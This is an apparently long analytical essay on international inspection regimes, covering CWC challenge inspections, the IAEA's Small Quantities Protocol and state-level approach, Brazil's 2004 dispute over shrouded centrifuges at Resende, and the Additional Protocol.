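Any government with military secrets would worry about having to open any building to foreigners within days, so the convention allows what it calls managed access. The host may shroud equipment, log off computers and put away papers, or limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they pick at random. It may also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether scheduled chemicals are present, so that the results don't reveal what else the site makes. A host that holds something back must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it is hiding has nothing to do with chemical weapons. For example, if the host covers a secret aircraft, inspectors might still test the hangar floor for traces of nerve agent.

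The technique works whenever the host can keep its secrets without hiding a violation. It works less well when inspectors need to see the object the host wants to hide, as with Brazil's centrifuges at Resende.

The prospect of being inspected on equal terms helped produce this compromise. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections almost anywhere, when few people expected Moscow to agree. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, and American officials then had to consider Soviet-bloc inspectors entering their most secret buildings. By 1991 Washington was arguing for more protection for the inspected state.

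### A right that nobody has used

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection or the convention's other special procedure, an investigation of alleged use. No public record up to late November 2026 shows a request since then.

Governments have used milder procedures instead of challenge inspections. The OPCW has sent ad hoc missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and Britain, many of them at the invitation of the country concerned. Many parties have also not made the practical arrangements for a challenge inspection. According to the readiness report, for example, 51 had not named the airport or border crossing where inspectors should arrive, and 107 had supplied no information on radio frequencies. These duties are the same for every party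 and require very little, so neglect seems a likelier explanation than protest.

The most recent opportunity has been in Sudan. The United States concluded in 2025 that the Sudanese army had used chemical weapons the year before. Some parties have asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX, a step short of inspection. The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Washington called for immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors and confirmed a second round of sanctions.

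Washington could have requested a challenge inspection itself. *Soudan* (2026), from the Sudanese state news agency SUNA, reports that the case was still at the stage of clarification requests in November. It also carries the Sudanese government's claim that it had offered a field investigation and the Americans had not replied. The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told a meeting of members the same week that nobody had given her staff detailed information. allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) reports that Sudan lost its place on the Executive Council at that meeting. Sudan has been sanctioned and has lost its seat without an international inspection that might have confirmed the charge or cleared Sudan.

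Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that challenge inspections go unused when a great power protects the suspected violator. This explanation fits Syria under Bashar al-Assad, whom Russia backed. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still called such a request "uncharted territory" two years after the gas attack on the town of Douma. The explanation fits Sudan less well. An accuser also has to direct inspectors to a specific place, which may expose its intelligence sources, and if they find nothing, the suspect looks innocent. Any accuser faces these risks, but a state with no satellites or spies would seldom know which building to name, so an equal right to demand inspections is much more useful to some parties than to others.

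### Exceptions and special terms

The United States wrote exceptions for itself into domestic law. The convention forbids reservations to its articles, but the act of Congress that implemented it in 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. This contradicts the duty to admit a challenge inspection, though no president has had to use the power because no state has requested one. The act also bars samples from leaving the country for analysis, which would keep suspicious ones out of foreign laboratories. Congress and the executive took so long to set rules for private companies that inspectors did not begin visiting American commercial plants until 2000, three years after they began visiting those in other countries.

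The two largest possessors also missed the convention's deadline for destroying their weapons, which was 2007 with a possible extension to 2012. In 2011 the parties voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let late possessors continue destroying their weapons under closer reporting. Leniency was reasonable because the work was dangerous and both governments were plainly doing it.

Syria got much stricter terms. It joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a nerve-agent attack that killed hundreds, according to al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020). The Executive Council gave it until the middle of 2014 to eliminate its whole programme. Inspectors could also visit any site that another party linked to the programme, unless the director-general thought the visit unwarranted. This amounts to a standing challenge inspection for a single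 country. The Secretariat still has to report on the case every month to the Council and the UN Security Council, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

These terms had some basis in the general rules, which let the Council set the procedures for any state that joins after 2007 with a stockpile. Later discoveries also justified them. Assad's government had hidden part of its programme, and after it fell in December 2024 the OPCW learned of more than 100 locations that may have been involved. The new authorities have let inspectors in, but there have been setbacks. In January 2026 a team went to a military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that somebody had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier. On 9 July the Council restored by consensus the voting and other rights that Syria had lost in 2021, as Abdulghany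 describes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

Syria is also the only country where the OPCW has a standing mandate to name those responsible for chemical attacks. Member states must decide whether to extend that mandate elsewhere, and in November 2026 Britain asked them to do so over Russian conduct in Ukraine, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Russia wants the OPCW to stop this work altogether. Its envoy said that naming culprits goes beyond the organisation's mandate, according to TASS's *Russia calls for ending activities of OPCW Investigation and Identification Team*.

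Control of the organisation is more equal than at the IAEA, at least formally. No country has a permanent seat or a veto on the Executive Council. Censor.NET's *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) reports that Russia failed to win election to the council in 2025, for the third time in a row. A senior Chinese diplomat quoted by China Daily (2025) complained that members now turn to votes too readily, and blamed geopolitics for dividing the organisation.

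Powerful states also have influence outside the voting rules. In April 2002 the United States led a campaign to dismiss the OPCW's first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, less than two years after members had unanimously given him a second term. The United States accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, because OPCW inspectors in Baghdad would have weakened the American case for war. The parties removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The next year a tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation. It did not settle which account of the motive was right, but later directors-general knew that a powerful member could have them removed.

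### Why equality was possible

The usual explanation is that the major powers no longer had much use for chemical weapons. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can keep fighting through a gas attack, and both superpowers had nuclear weapons to deter one. Ageing munitions were also dangerous to store. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to stop production and make deep cuts. If that explanation is right, the convention doesn't show that great powers would accept equal inspection of a weapon they valued.

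This objection is largely right, but equality was not inevitable. In 1989 the United States proposed to keep 2 percent of its stockpile until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined, which would have created a class of states allowed to possess them indefinitely. President George H. W. Bush dropped the idea in May 1991, shortly after defeating Iraq without using such weapons.

Renouncing a weapon does not by itself lead states to accept equal inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, binds all its parties alike, and the great powers formally renounced biological weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed verification system because of worries about proprietary information. American chemical manufacturers, by contrast, helped shape the inspection rules for their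 own plants and lobbied the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because it restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it.

Equal rules seem to have helped persuade some states that objected to the NPT to join the chemical convention. India, which rejects the NPT as discriminatory, joined, admitted to a stockpile it had denied having, and destroyed it under inspection by 2009. But chemical weapons mattered less to India than nuclear ones, so equality alone doesn't explain its choice. The two treaties also have almost the same number of members.

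At least one major power may not have given these weapons up. Britain accuses Russia of using Novichok nerve agents in England in 2018 and against Navalny in 2020, and calls it the gravest threat to the convention in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Russia denies using them. If Britain is right, Russia kept a secret capability while inspectors watched it destroy 40,000 tonnes of declared agent. Britain has had the right to demand a challenge inspection in Russia all along but has never done so.

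## How are nuclear inspections reduced for states with little nuclear material?

A non-nuclear-weapon state can conclude a Small Quantities Protocol alongside its comprehensive safeguards agreement. The protocol suspends many of the agreement's procedures for as long as the state has very little nuclear material. More than half of the states with a comprehensive agreement have one of these protocols. Similarly, most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention get no routine inspections because their plants fall below its thresholds.

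### The limits

The original protocol applies only while a state meets two conditions, according to UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East*. The state's nuclear material must stay within the limits in paragraph 37 of the model safeguards agreement, and none of it may be in a "facility", meaning a reactor, a fuel or enrichment plant, or something comparable. If the state fails to meet either condition, the full procedures apply.

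Paragraph 37 was written for a different purpose. It lists how much material any state may ask the IAEA to exempt from safeguards, and it repeats the amounts in the agency's older system from the 1960s, which James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces:

- 1 kg in total of plutonium and enriched uranium, with the uranium counted at less than its full weight
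- 10 tonnes in total of natural uranium and of depleted uranium above 0.5 percent enrichment
- 20 tonnes of depleted uranium at or below 0.5 percent
- 20 tonnes of thorium

The discount for enriched uranium depends on its enrichment *e*, the fraction that is uranium-235:

*counted weight = actual weight × e, if e is 20 percent or more*

*counted weight = actual weight × 5e², if e is below 20 percent*

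A state could therefore have 80 kg of uranium enriched to 5 percent, a typical level for power-reactor fuel, because 80 × 5 × 0.05² = 1 kg. At 90 percent enrichment, which is suitable for weapons, about 1.1 kg would reach the limit.

The limit for plutonium is an eighth of the IAEA's significant quantity. The limit for natural uranium is looser, at 10 tonnes, which is a whole significant quantity. But a state would have to enrich natural uranium, or turn some of it into plutonium in a reactor, before it could make a bomb, and putting the uranium into an enrichment plant or a reactor would end the protocol.

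### A state with five kilograms of uranium

Suppose a country's only nuclear material is 5 kg of natural uranium in a university chemistry department. That is 0.05 percent of the 10-tonne limit, and a laboratory this small doesn't count as a facility. The country's duties depend on whether it has the original protocol, the version the IAEA's Board of Governors adopted in 2005, or no protocol.

| Duty | Original protocol | Revised protocol | No protocol |
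|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the uranium out of weapons and maintain national accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send the IAEA an initial report listing the 5 kg | No | Yes | Yes |
| Let inspectors check it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report imports and exports | Once a year | Once a year | Within 30 days of the end of the month |
| Tell the IAEA about a planned reactor | Six months before nuclear material goes in | As soon as the government decides to build | As early as possible before nuclear material goes in |

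Even without a protocol, the model agreement would allow the IAEA only one routine inspection a year for so little material. The revised protocol therefore mainly saves the country paperwork. That still matters to a government with one or two officials working on nuclear regulation.

### What the Board changed in 2005

According to the IAEA, the original protocol has been available since 1971, and its text was standardised in 1974. It was flawed because it excused states from reporting how much nuclear material they had and from letting anyone check, even though they qualified by having little. Without an initial report, inspectors also lacked the opening stock figure they needed for the basic safeguards calculation.

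In September 2005 the Board decided that this was a weakness in the safeguards system. The revised text restored the initial report and the right to inspect. As Liou explains, it also excluded any country with an existing or planned nuclear facility, even if the facility was still empty.

The Board could stop offering the old text, but it couldn't change protocols already in force. Each government had to agree to the change in an exchange of letters, and many were slow to do so. In the year to June 2017, the IAEA recorded one amendment, which brought the number of states on the revised text to 56. By June 2021, it counted 67 on the revised text and 28 still on the original. The latest full count, in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), is 86 states on the revised text and 13 on the original at the end of June 2025. By subtraction,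 another 84 states had a comprehensive agreement and no operative protocol.

The IAEA has since put pressure on states that still have the original protocol by no longer drawing its yearly conclusion on peaceful use for them. For 2024, it drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and the other 15 all had the original protocol. In June 2026 the European Union was still urging the remaining governments to update or give up their protocols, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*.

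States face no automatic penalty for missing a conclusion, so the case for changing the protocol rests mostly on reputation. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, told governments that the change would bring "elevated status in the eyes of neighbours, allies, and strategic competitors". It also said they would have more opportunity to work with the IAEA on peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

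None of this establishes why the holdouts delayed, but inertia seems likelier than protest. The revised duties are small, and the number of holdouts has more than halved since 2021, while the IAEA has been offering help with the change. Guinea and Somalia, two of the three NPT parties that still lacked a comprehensive agreement at the end of 2025, brought theirs into force in 2026. They accepted the Additional Protocol at the same time, which governments resisting inspection would be unlikely to do.

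### Saudi Arabia's empty reactor

Saudi Arabia signed its safeguards agreement in June 2005, three months before the Board revised the protocol, and still had the original text when the agreement took effect in 2009. It later ordered a small research reactor for Riyadh from an Argentine company. Hiroshima for Global Peace cites the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that the reactor was almost complete by November 2023. The protocol still applied because the reactor contained no nuclear material.

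Under the revised text, Saudi Arabia would have lost the protocol when it decided to build the reactor. Under the original text, the IAEA had no right to check the reactor in Riyadh against its design, and the government had to notify the agency only six months before loading the fuel. The IAEA spent years asking the Saudis to change the arrangement.

The reactor itself posed little danger, since its power was low and the Saudi government had not hidden it. Other governments were more concerned about Saudi Arabia's longer-term plans. VOA reported that the country wanted eventually to enrich uranium, and that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had said for years that it would develop nuclear weapons if Iran did. Despite these ambitions, Saudi Arabia was operating under rules designed for countries with almost no nuclear activity.

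In September 2023 Saudi Arabia's energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, announced that the country would give up the protocol. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, he submitted the formal request in July 2024 and told the IAEA's members in September that he expected the change to take effect by the end of December. The IAEA lists the protocol as rescinded in 2024.

The Washington Institute's *Saudi Arabia Signals It Will Accept Stricter Nuclear Inspections* interprets the 2023 announcement as a concession in talks over normalising relations with Israel. That may be right, but the Saudis gave up little unless they meant to leave the reactor empty. Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia says it plans tougher IAEA checks on its nuclear activities* (2023) points out that loading nuclear material into the reactor would have ended the exemptions anyway.

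Nothing here suggests that Saudi Arabia broke its agreement, but the IAEA would have had difficulty finding out if it had. Light obligations are reasonable while a state has very little nuclear activity, but they also remove the reports and visits that would reveal an increase. The reactor was public knowledge. To find a secret one, the agency would have depended on satellite images or tips from other governments. The revised protocol reduces this problem by giving inspectors a baseline and a right of access, although a government that intends to cheat can still leave new activity out of its reports.

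### Planning inspections for a whole state

Under the protocol, the level of inspection depends on fixed numbers. For states with larger programmes, the IAEA increasingly relies on assessing the country as a whole. Inspectors used to work mainly from criteria for each type of facility, so two similar reactors got much the same checks wherever they were. Under the "state-level concept", which the IAEA set out in a 2013 report, the checks also depend on what else the country could do with the material.

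The IAEA's 2025 report describes the current procedure:

1. Analysts identify the routes by which the state could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting declared fuel, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one.
2. They estimate how long each route would take, and class it as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more).
3. They set higher detection goals for short routes and for those that use the most sensitive material, such as separated plutonium.
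4. A group of IAEA staff chooses the inspections and other measures that would meet those goals, and decides how often to carry them out.
5. Several levels of managers review the plan, and the head of the safeguards department approves it.

Suppose two countries have identical reactors and the same amount of spent fuel, but only one has engineers who know how to extract plutonium from the fuel and an industry that could build the plant. The other would have to start from nothing. The first country could build a bomb sooner, so the IAEA has reason to check its spent fuel more often. That is a sensible use of inspectors, but it means a country can face closer inspection because of its skills, even if it has done nothing suspicious.

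Russia objected strongly when the IAEA presented the idea, and several developing countries shared its concerns. The critics feared that judgments about whole countries could become political, with IAEA staff going easier on governments they found co-operative or relying on intelligence that Western governments had chosen to pass on. A state also can't check an analyst's estimate that it is two years from a bomb as easily as it can check a limit of 10 tonnes. Russia is largely exempt from inspections, so it may have cared more about limiting Western influence over the IAEA, though that motive wouldn't make its objection wrong.

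Member states asked for clarification at the Board in September 2013. After nearly a year of consultations, the IAEA responded with its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which the members' annual resolutions have since welcomed. The IAEA also made its estimates more uniform by working out standard times for processing material in a model secret plant, with help from experts supplied by the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia. Sending experts suggests that the Russian government preferred to shape the method rather than boycott it, though it doesn't mean that Russia endorsed the policy.

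The IAEA says the procedure lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination" and gives neither side any new rights or duties. By mid-2025 it had applied the refined method to 45 states. The expected number of yearly field checks stayed the same or fell for almost all of them and rose slightly for a few. Those results are reassuring, but they come from the agency defending its own method, and outsiders cannot compare the plans because the IAEA doesn't publish them.

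The 45 states are also the easy cases, because all have an Additional Protocol and the IAEA has concluded that all their nuclear material is in peaceful use. The IAEA is still adapting the method for other states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, where accusations of bias are more likely. It will consider the five nuclear-weapon states only after that.

### Is scaling by activity resented?

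Scaling inspections to a state's nuclear activity has drawn much less resentment than the NPT's division of states into two classes. Non-aligned states have campaigned against the exemption for the five nuclear powers, but no similar campaign has opposed the Small Quantities Protocol. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan complained about competitors who were exempt from inspection, not about countries with no reactors.

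This is partly because a state's position under the protocol can change. Saudi Arabia lost its reduced inspections by building a reactor, and a country that closed its last nuclear plant and shipped the fuel abroad could become eligible for them. States can't move between the NPT's two classes in this way. The reason for the unequal treatment is also easier to accept. A country with 5 kg of uranium has little to inspect, whereas the United States has a great deal that inspectors don't examine.

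But the lack of protest is only moderate evidence. The states with the protocol benefit from it, so they have no reason to object, and the more heavily inspected states lose very little when the IAEA skips a university laboratory. The reaction of a state that is inspected unusually often is a better test. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace, Iran told other NPT parties in 2023 that inspectors had made 448 inspections there in 2022, more than in Japan and Canada combined. It cited the number as proof of its co-operation and did not ask for fewer visits, but it complained that outside powers were trying to manipulate the IAEA's agenda. That September it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors and called this a response to political abuse of the IAEA by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Iran had an obvious interest in discrediting the inspectors, but like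 Russia, it objected to who might influence their decisions, not to the principle that states with more nuclear activity should get more inspections.

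## How was the 2004 dispute over Brazil's hidden centrifuges settled?

In 2004 Brazil accepted that inspectors should visit its new uranium enrichment plant at Resende but did not want them to see the centrifuges, so officials put panels around the machines. Brazil and the IAEA argued for most of the year about how much inspectors needed to see. Under a compromise reached by the end of November, inspectors would see the pipes and valves and monitor the uranium going in and out more closely, while the most sensitive parts stayed covered.

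Brazil had joined the NPT in 1998 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it had to accept IAEA safeguards on the whole plant. It was also subject to inspection by the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which it runs jointly with Argentina.

### What inspectors need to know about a cascade

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, far less than reactor fuel or a bomb needs. A centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a cylinder tens of thousands of times a minute. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE, the spin pushes the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall, and the operator draws off the gas nearer the middle, which has slightly more uranium-235. Because one machine raises the share very little, engineers pipe many together in a cascade.

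The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. In *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, Palmer and Milhollin (2004) measured the work each takes in separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. Enriching 3,000 kg of uranium to 3.5 percent for reactor fuel takes more than 2,000 units, over half of the roughly 3,500 needed in total to enrich it further and produce enough material for one bomb. The first cascade at Resende was due to supply 20,000 units a year, enough in theory for five or six bombs. The article angered the Brazilian government, although it found little evidence that Brazil wanted a bomb.

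Inspectors at such a plant want to know that nobody has diverted the declared uranium or enriched any of it beyond the declared level. At Resende that level was 5 percent, according to the official statement in Agência Brasil's *Foreign Ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states* (2004). Measuring what enters and leaves answers much of this, because a cascade neither creates nor destroys uranium. Apart from the small amount still inside the machines:

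*F = P + W*

*F × f = P × p + W × w*

*F* is the weight of the uranium fed in, *P* that of the enriched product and *W* that of the depleted uranium left over. The lowercase letters are the share of uranium-235 in each. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium at 0.711 percent, with product at 5 percent and leftovers at 0.3 percent. The equations then give about 87 kg of product and 913 kg of leftovers. If the operator can show only 77 kg of product, 10 kg is missing. If the operator has enriched some of the declared uranium further, samples of the product or a shortage of uranium-235 in the accounts should reveal it.

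Brazil argued that this was enough. The weakness is uranium that never passes the measuring points. Palmer and Milhollin warned that someone could connect a hidden supply behind the screen. The declared 1,000 kg would still balance, and inspectors would only conclude that the plant was less efficient than it was. Nothing obliges Brazil to enrich a fixed amount, so a low output would not look like a violation. Squassoni and Fite mention a related criticism of safeguards at centrifuge plants generally in *Brazil as Litmus Test*. The IAEA doesn't verify how much each machine can enrich, so an operator could understate the plant's capacity and use the rest in secret.

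### From the blocked visits to the agreement

Brazil and ABACC had agreed on an inspection plan for Resende in September 2003, but Brazil still had to reach terms with the IAEA. When the agency's inspectors came early in 2004, panels hid both the rotors and the outer casings of the centrifuges. Morrison, in *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*, says Brazil refused to show them in February and March, while other accounts say April. The earlier dates are more likely, since the *Washington Post* had reported the refusals by 4 April.

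Brazil offered inspectors partial access. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*, officials said that inspectors could test the area around the plant and the uranium entering and leaving it. But the plant held no uranium yet. The panels made it harder for inspectors to do their immediate task, which was to check the building against the design information Brazil had supplied.

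Both sides had reasons to compromise. Brazil wanted to start the plant and needed an agreement on inspections to do so. The IAEA had already let the Brazilian navy, which designed the centrifuges, shield a group of them for several years at a pilot plant, and Brazil could ask why the same arrangement wouldn't work at Resende. Palmer and Milhollin argued that size matters because the material unaccounted for at an industrial plant could be large enough to hide a diversion.

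Brazil presented a new proposal in Vienna in September, and the talks resumed. NotiEn's *Brazil Stands Firm on Inspections, IAEA Backs Down* (2004) reports that Brazil offered to lower the roughly two-metre-high panels enough to reveal the tubes leading to and from the centrifuges. Three inspectors visited on 19 October. They could see pipes and valves but not the other components, according to Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*, and the head of Brazil's nuclear commission said the IAEA had stopped asking for "total and unrestricted access". The agency's spokeswoman, Melissa Fleming, insisted the IAEA would not compromise on its basic technical requirements.

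The inspectors returned in mid-November. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2004), they and ABACC tested and approved a method that used photographs to verify the design of the first cascade without seeing the centrifuges directly. On 25 November the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, confirmed an agreement in principle. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* reports that he was confident the agreement would allow "credible inspections" and still protect commercial secrets.

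The terms are confidential, so outsiders rely on press reports and specialists. Morrison reports that Brazil agreed to smaller panels. According to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the plant's first module, a group of four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. Presumably the new casings would themselves hide the bearings, so inspectors could see the outside of the machines without learning how they worked. The IAEA also got more surveillance where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades.

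The table sets out what each of the main checks can and can't show.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing and sampling uranium at entry and exit | Missing uranium, or declared product above 5 percent | Uranium that enters and leaves by another route |
| Cameras at the feed and withdrawal points | Unreported movements there between visits | A connection somewhere else |
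| A view of the pipes and valves | Connections that differ from the declared design | Anything still behind the panels, and the capacity of each machine |
| Swipe samples, which pick up traces of uranium from surfaces | Traces of uranium enriched beyond the declared level | Extra uranium enriched only to a permitted level |

Secret production of ordinary reactor-grade uranium is therefore the most difficult case for inspectors, because it would leave the same traces as declared production. This uranium is not bomb material, but an operator could enrich it further somewhere else. Unannounced visits make secret production riskier for the operator. On such visits to the navy's enrichment plants at Aramar in 2004, inspectors used neutron detectors near the cascades. ABACC's training course that year included a simulated shielded cylinder of uranium gas, which suggests that inspectors were looking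 for hidden supplies.

The IAEA gave up a full view of the centrifuges, but in return it got to see more than Brazil had offered in the spring, and it received a promise about later modules. NotiEn described the outcome as the IAEA backing down, but it was writing in October, before the terms were final. According to a cable in Scoop's *Brazil and the IAEA*, a Brazilian diplomat told the American embassy that the matter was routine and that Brazil already had safeguards at 35 other facilities. Brazil began testing the plant with uranium gas in February 2005 and formally opened it in May 2006. The joint inspections continue. In December 2025 ABACC trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA in the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, partly at Resende.

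### Why Brazil hid the machines

Brazil said it hid the centrifuges to protect its technology, "as all countries in the world do", in the words of its science minister, Eduardo Campos (Agência Brasil, *Brazil is open to inspection of nuclear facilities*, 2004). Officials claimed that the centrifuges were 25 to 30 percent more efficient than existing ones because electromagnetic bearings held up the rotor and reduced friction. Squassoni and Fite report that the design used two magnetic bearings instead of one, and that Brazil worried it would have only two hours to cover the sensitive parts before inspectors came in. The foreign minister, Celso Amorim, also cited technological secrets to explain why Brazil would delay the Additional Protocol (Agência Brasil, *Amorim*, 2004).

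Brazil had some legal support for hiding the centrifuges, since its safeguards agreement includes the usual protection for technological secrets. But as Morrison points out, the agreement also entitles the IAEA to do what verification requires.

The efficiency claim is harder to assess because the secrecy kept outsiders from testing it. Some critics said that Urenco, a European enrichment company, had tried a similar bearing design and abandoned it as inefficient. The IAEA had been inspecting centrifuge plants for about 20 years, including in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, where operators also had secrets to protect.

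Palmer and Milhollin thought Brazil was more likely to be hiding the origin of the design. They pointed to Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco. Brazil arrested him in 1996, when Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq. NotiEn reports that the Brazilian navy admitted he had worked on "ultrasecret" military projects. Other evidence of foreign help with the earlier programme includes a West German lathe that Brazil secretly imported to make centrifuge parts.

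Palmer and Milhollin inferred that the machines at Resende used Urenco's design and that Brazil put up the panels to conceal it, but the evidence does not establish either claim. The evidence is even weaker for a rumour that some of the technology came from the black-market network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. A former American defence official attributed the rumour to speculation by IAEA officials. Brazil denied it, and Campos said the technology was entirely Brazilian.

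Brazil's resentment of unequal treatment is well documented, but little evidence links it to the panels. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had called the NPT discriminatory during his 2002 campaign. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed keeping enrichment technology from countries that did not already have working plants, which would have further divided the states without nuclear weapons. A Brazilian diplomat called this unacceptable and told the *Washington Post*, "We don't like treaties that are discriminatory in their intent." The foreign ministry's statement in April also complained about the lack of progress on disarmament, but it defended the restrictions at Resende as a way to protect technological secrets and commercial interests, not as a response to inequality.

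Bush made his proposal in the same month as the first reported refusal, which suggests a link, but the navy had already been shielding centrifuges at its pilot plant for years. The best-supported motive is therefore protecting the design, whether Brazil invented it or got part of it from abroad. The settlement doesn't show which is true, because Brazil would have had a reason to hide the bearings in either case. They would interest a competitor and might also identify the original designer. Resentment probably made Brazil less willing to give way.

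### Brazil and Iran

The dispute came at an awkward time for the IAEA, which was investigating an Iranian enrichment programme that had been secret until recently. In September 2004 the agency asked Iran, but not Brazil, to suspend enrichment. The United States also treated the two countries very differently.

On his way to Brazil on 4 October, US Secretary of State Colin Powell said there was "no proliferation concern on our part" (*Remarks to the Press En Route to Sao Paulo*, 2004). He still wanted Brazil to satisfy the IAEA and eventually accept the Additional Protocol. The next day a reporter asked whether the dispute might help Iran and North Korea resist inspections. Powell replied that Brazil could not be "put in the same category as Iran or North Korea" (*Powell Remarks With Brazilian FM Celso Amorim*, 2004). He said North Korea had expelled inspectors and the IAEA had to pry information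 out of Iran, whose programme he believed was aimed partly at a weapon. He did not expect a deal with Brazil to give either country more bargaining power.

Critics saw a second double standard, between Brazil and Iran, which were both non-nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. Palmer and Milhollin argued that the treaty gave no legal ground for treating them differently, so Iran could demand any concession that Brazil won. Slevin's *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility* (2004) quotes James Goodby, a former American nuclear negotiator: "You have to apply the same rules to adversaries as you do to friends." Wolfsthal and Williams (2004), in *Brazil Tests Bush Policies on Proliferation*, did not think Brazil was seeking a bomb either, but they objected that Washington was undercutting the IAEA by staying out of the dispute just when the agency needed support over Iran.

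Brazil's case did differ from Iran's. Brazil had been open about its enrichment plans since the early 1990s, and its secret nuclear programme in the 1980s came before it joined the NPT. Iran had concealed its enrichment work while a party to the treaty. That is a good reason, unrelated to friendship, to investigate Iran more thoroughly. It is a weaker reason to let Brazil cover its machines, because a panel blocks an inspector's view whether or not the government is honest. Inspections are supposed to make it unnecessary to rely on a judgment of the government's honesty.

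Brazil's position was not entirely consistent. At the IAEA's annual conference in September, Campos defended every state's right to peaceful nuclear energy, yet Brazil said it was unacceptable to compare it with countries caught doing secret nuclear work. Standing beside Powell, Amorim compared inspectors to tax officials, who examine a suspect's bank records and tap his phone but only check that an ordinary citizen's file adds up. In effect, he was asking for lighter inspection on the basis of trust. It is hard to decide who deserves that trust, and Powell gave his assurance about Brazil before the IAEA had accepted any arrangement for Resende.

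## Why do Brazil and Egypt refuse the Additional Protocol?

The compromise at Resende concerned a plant that Brazil had declared, whereas the Additional Protocol deals mostly with what a state has not declared. Neither Brazil nor Egypt has ever signed it. Both governments say they already do what the NPT requires and shouldn't accept more while other countries escape inspection. Brazil complains mainly about the five nuclear-weapon states, and Egypt mainly about Israel.

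### What the protocol adds

Iraq was an NPT party with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. For years, IAEA inspectors visited the research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared uranium in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraqi scientists had been working on enrichment in other buildings at the same site and that Iraq had been building much larger enrichment plants elsewhere. The inspectors had missed this work because Iraq kept it away from the points they were allowed to inspect.

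The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but it would have needed to know where to look. The protocol therefore gives the IAEA more information and broader access, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) explains.

| | Comprehensive agreement alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that handle it | Also uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, workshops that make parts such as centrifuge rotors, exports of specialised equipment, and plans for the next ten years |
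| Where inspectors go | Mostly strategic points at declared facilities | Also any place on a nuclear site, the other declared locations and, for sampling, places that the IAEA names |
| Usual notice | A week, or 24 hours at the most sensitive plants | 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting |
| Environmental samples | At places already open to inspectors | Also at places opened by the protocol |

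To take an environmental sample, inspectors wipe a surface with a cotton cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory, which measures the isotopes in particles too small to see. Uranium dust is hard to clean up completely, so a sample can reveal work that ended years earlier.

Iran applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021, when it stopped in response to the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal. During that time, the IAEA used the protocol to visit places that Iran had not declared. Hiroshima for Global Peace recounts that samples from one of them, reportedly a warehouse at Turquzabad, contained several kinds of uranium, including low-enriched uranium with uranium-236, an isotope that forms when uranium has been in a reactor. Samples from two other sites contained man-made uranium particles. At the end of 2022, Iran had still not explained the particles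 to the IAEA's satisfaction.

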